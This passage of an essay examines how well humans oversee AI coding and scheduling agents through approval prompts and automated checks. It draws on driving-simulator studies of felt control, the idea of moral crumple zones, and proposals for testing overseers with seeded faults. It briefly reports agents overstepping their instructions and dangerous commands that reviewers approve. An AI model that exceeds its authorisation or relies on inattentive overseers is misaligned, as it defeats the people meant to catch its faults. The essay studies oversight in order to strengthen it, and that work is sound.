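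*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions by players of a browser game who approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. On average, players missed a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands. If Anthropic's testers had similar knowledge, most of them could probably have recognised a clearly dangerous command by reading it carefully. But the players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, so they had good reason to read carefully. Real overseers may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

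The game also shows why counting caught faults is not enough to assess oversight. Wauters reports that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Some of the other players who caught every threat had blocked every command, which does not show that they could recognise a threat.

None of these studies asked people how much control they felt. Still, the testers could block any command, and they had several of the cues that usually make people feel in charge. Most of them approved the dangerous command anyway. Any feeling of control the prompts gave them was not enough to keep them reading.

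Users also change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News, an Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. This may mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. The Decoder plays down the increase in interruptions, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

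We can't tell from the interruption rate who is right. An agent that runs without approvals may do more in each turn, which gives users more occasions to interrupt it. People also interrupt for reasons other than a fault, such as remembering something they forgot to ask for. And users who stayed for 750 sessions may already have worked differently from other users when they began. To tell whether their oversight improved, we would need to know how many of the agent's faults they stopped.

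Replacing the approval prompts with an automated check still lets some unauthorized actions through. Anthropic's March article reports that its check missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. It calls the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. To justify its use, an automated check would have to be much better than a person who approves prompts out of habit, but not better than a careful reader, and the August results suggest that careful readers are rare.

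### Drivers who feel in control

Driving studies have measured the feeling of control directly, though not with AI agents. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research into what makes drivers of self-driving vehicles take back control. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over. Respondents generally accepted responsibility when using such a vehicle, but their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to retake control if something went wrong.

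This counts against the idea that a stronger sense of agency makes people readier to step in. The evidence is limited because people's stated intentions may not match what they do in an emergency, and a small effect could have gone undetected. Displaying an AI's intentions can also raise trust, as it did in the cooking game, and the finding about trust suggests that this may make an overseer less watchful.

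Researchers who study automated vehicles and weapons often use a stricter standard than whether the operator feels in control, called *meaningful human control*. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, explains Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 version, which has two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the reasons and intentions of the relevant people. *Tracing* means that its behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. A self-driving car can meet both conditions while nobody is steering.

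Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency, including the dot game, supports the theory of meaningful human control, because people keep their sense of agency when a machine serves their larger goals, even if it overrides an immediate command. The theory likewise allows a larger goal (keeping burglars out) to outweigh a smaller one (leaving a door unlocked for convenience). On this view, an overseer's feeling of control could be a rough sign that a system is tracking her intentions.

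An operator's feeling of control is only as reliable as her view of the results, and it is weak evidence of tracing. In an example from Tiebosch's thesis, an operator called Mark, who has no medical training, tells an AI system to diagnose a patient. The system does what he intended, so it meets the tracking condition. If the diagnosis is wrong, it would be unreasonable to hold Mark morally responsible, because he did not understand how the system reached it. He could still have felt in control.

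*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers' perceptions with their behaviour. In a driving simulator, 24 people used an automated system that controlled the car's speed and helped to steer. In every automated trial, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a crash. In half of these trials, the driver and the system steered together throughout (*haptic shared control*). In the rest, the system steered alone until the driver applied enough force to the wheel to take over (*traded control*). After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had had sufficient control.

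Drivers reported more control when they reacted more slowly (p = .014), after the analysis allowed for the steering mode and for differences between drivers. George and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction, which makes her feel that she did more. Complacency could also explain the result, since people who feel in control may relax, but the researchers point out that drivers both reported more control and reacted faster with shared steering than with traded control.

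The two patterns may be compatible. Shared steering keeps drivers using their hands, which could make them both quicker to react and more aware of their influence. Within either mode, a driver who felt secure might still respond late. The gap in reaction times may also be partly due to measurement, because the researchers detected responses differently in the two modes. But the minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was also longer with shared steering (p = .03), so the advantage is probably not just an artefact.

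The link between slow reactions and felt control is uncertain. It was one of 15 relationships between ratings and behaviour that the team tested. The drivers also rated their control after the emergency, so their ratings could reflect how it went. George and colleagues call their findings preliminary because all the participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. The study can't show that feeling in control makes drivers slower, but it gives designers reason not to assume that an interface with higher control ratings will produce faster reactions.

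Drivers were also more likely to feel that the car understood their intentions when it pushed less against their steering. But the system followed a route recorded in advance and could not adapt to anyone. The smooth interaction had given people the impression that the car knew what they wanted, which is dangerous for someone responsible for noticing when the car isn't doing what they intend.

### Responsibility and blame

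Perceived control might still be worth preserving because overseers who believe they can make a difference are more likely to try. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants who had one. People who feel that nothing depends on them have little reason to prepare, ask questions or raise an alarm.

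The same experiment also shows the value of an accurate sense of control. The participants without a choice were right to see a weaker link, because they had less influence. A more responsive display without any extra choice might have made them feel responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. *Don't blame me* recommends giving overseers meaningful choices and a real possibility of preventing harm, as well as better information. This fits Didion and colleagues' advice not to rely on intuitive feelings.

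Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. Feeling in control gives her none of these, but it can lead her and everyone else to believe she has all three. An overseer may apologise for approving a bad command at the end of a long day, even though almost nobody in her position would have caught it, much as people blamed themselves for a feed with random settings.

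The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if she had little control over the system. This protects the system and the organisations behind it. George and colleagues cite evidence that observers may wrongly blame the drivers of partly automated cars for accidents. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

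An approval prompt can easily create a moral crumple zone because it leaves a record. After a harmful action, the log shows that the user clicked "approve", but not that this was her sixtieth prompt of the afternoon or that she could not have predicted what the command would do. Her authority over the action may have been largely formal. A strong feeling of control makes this worse if it stops her from complaining beforehand that the job is impossible.

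Making overseers feel powerless wouldn't help, because someone who wrongly believes she can't stop an agent is no use either. A feeling of control is most valuable when it comes from control she actually has and weakens as that control weakens, because she then knows when to ask for help.

### Testing overseers

To know whether its overseers are effective, an organisation therefore has to measure more than how they feel. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that standards for doing this are still in development. According to the European Parliament's timeline, by October 2026 standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

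A *prediction test* measures understanding of the system. The overseer predicts how the agent will handle a new request, such as one involving a client whose calendar is private, and the agent then carries out the request in a test account. The test should include plenty of cases in which the agent fails. Otherwise, someone who always predicts success would be right about 98% of the time with the agent in the example, without understanding it at all. Overseers should also predict what their own controls will do, such as whether the stop button holds back emails already waiting to go out.

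*Seeded faults*, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, measure whether people notice mistakes during ordinary work. The tester must also count how many sound actions each overseer rejects, or someone who blocks everything will get the best score. The faults should range from obvious to subtle, because missing an obvious one suggests the overseer wasn't reading, while missing only subtle ones suggests she doesn't know enough. Timing also matters, because a test in the first ten minutes would have shown Anthropic's testers at their best.

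If real faults are rare, seeded faults should be rare too, because people who see many of them become suspicious, as the players of the browser game presumably did. But having few faults makes the results imprecise. If an overseer catches 8 of 20 seeded faults, her measured rate is 40%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Seeding even those 20 faults would take a thousand actions at a rate of one fault in every fifty. Pooling results across many overseers gives a usable figure for the job, though not for each person. Sterz and colleagues note that confronting people with system errors in training can help them recognise errors later, so telling overseers afterwards which faults they missed could also improve their performance.

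An overseer can recognise a fault too late to prevent its effects. A test of *successful interventions* lets the agent start doing something wrong in a safe copy of the real system and records what gets through before the overseer stops it. In the driving simulator, the measure was how close each car came to hitting the motorcyclist. For the scheduling agent, it could be how many of forty wrong emails the agent sent. If the user catches 0.8 faults a month but half of her interventions come too late, she prevents 0.4 a month.

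Overseers' ratings of control are still worth collecting alongside these tests, ideally before overseers learn their results. If people who feel more in control catch more faults at the same rate of false alarms, the feeling is a useful sign. If they don't catch more, the interface may be reassuring them without helping them. The remedy would then depend on which test they failed. Overseers who made poor predictions would need better information, those who overlooked obvious faults would need shorter sessions or fewer prompts, and those who intervened too late would need a faster way to stop the agent.

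The results also affect who is to blame when something goes wrong. If a company's own tests show that overseers reject only 5% of clearly dangerous commands after 50 prompts, the company cannot reasonably blame one person's negligence when an overseer later approves such a command.
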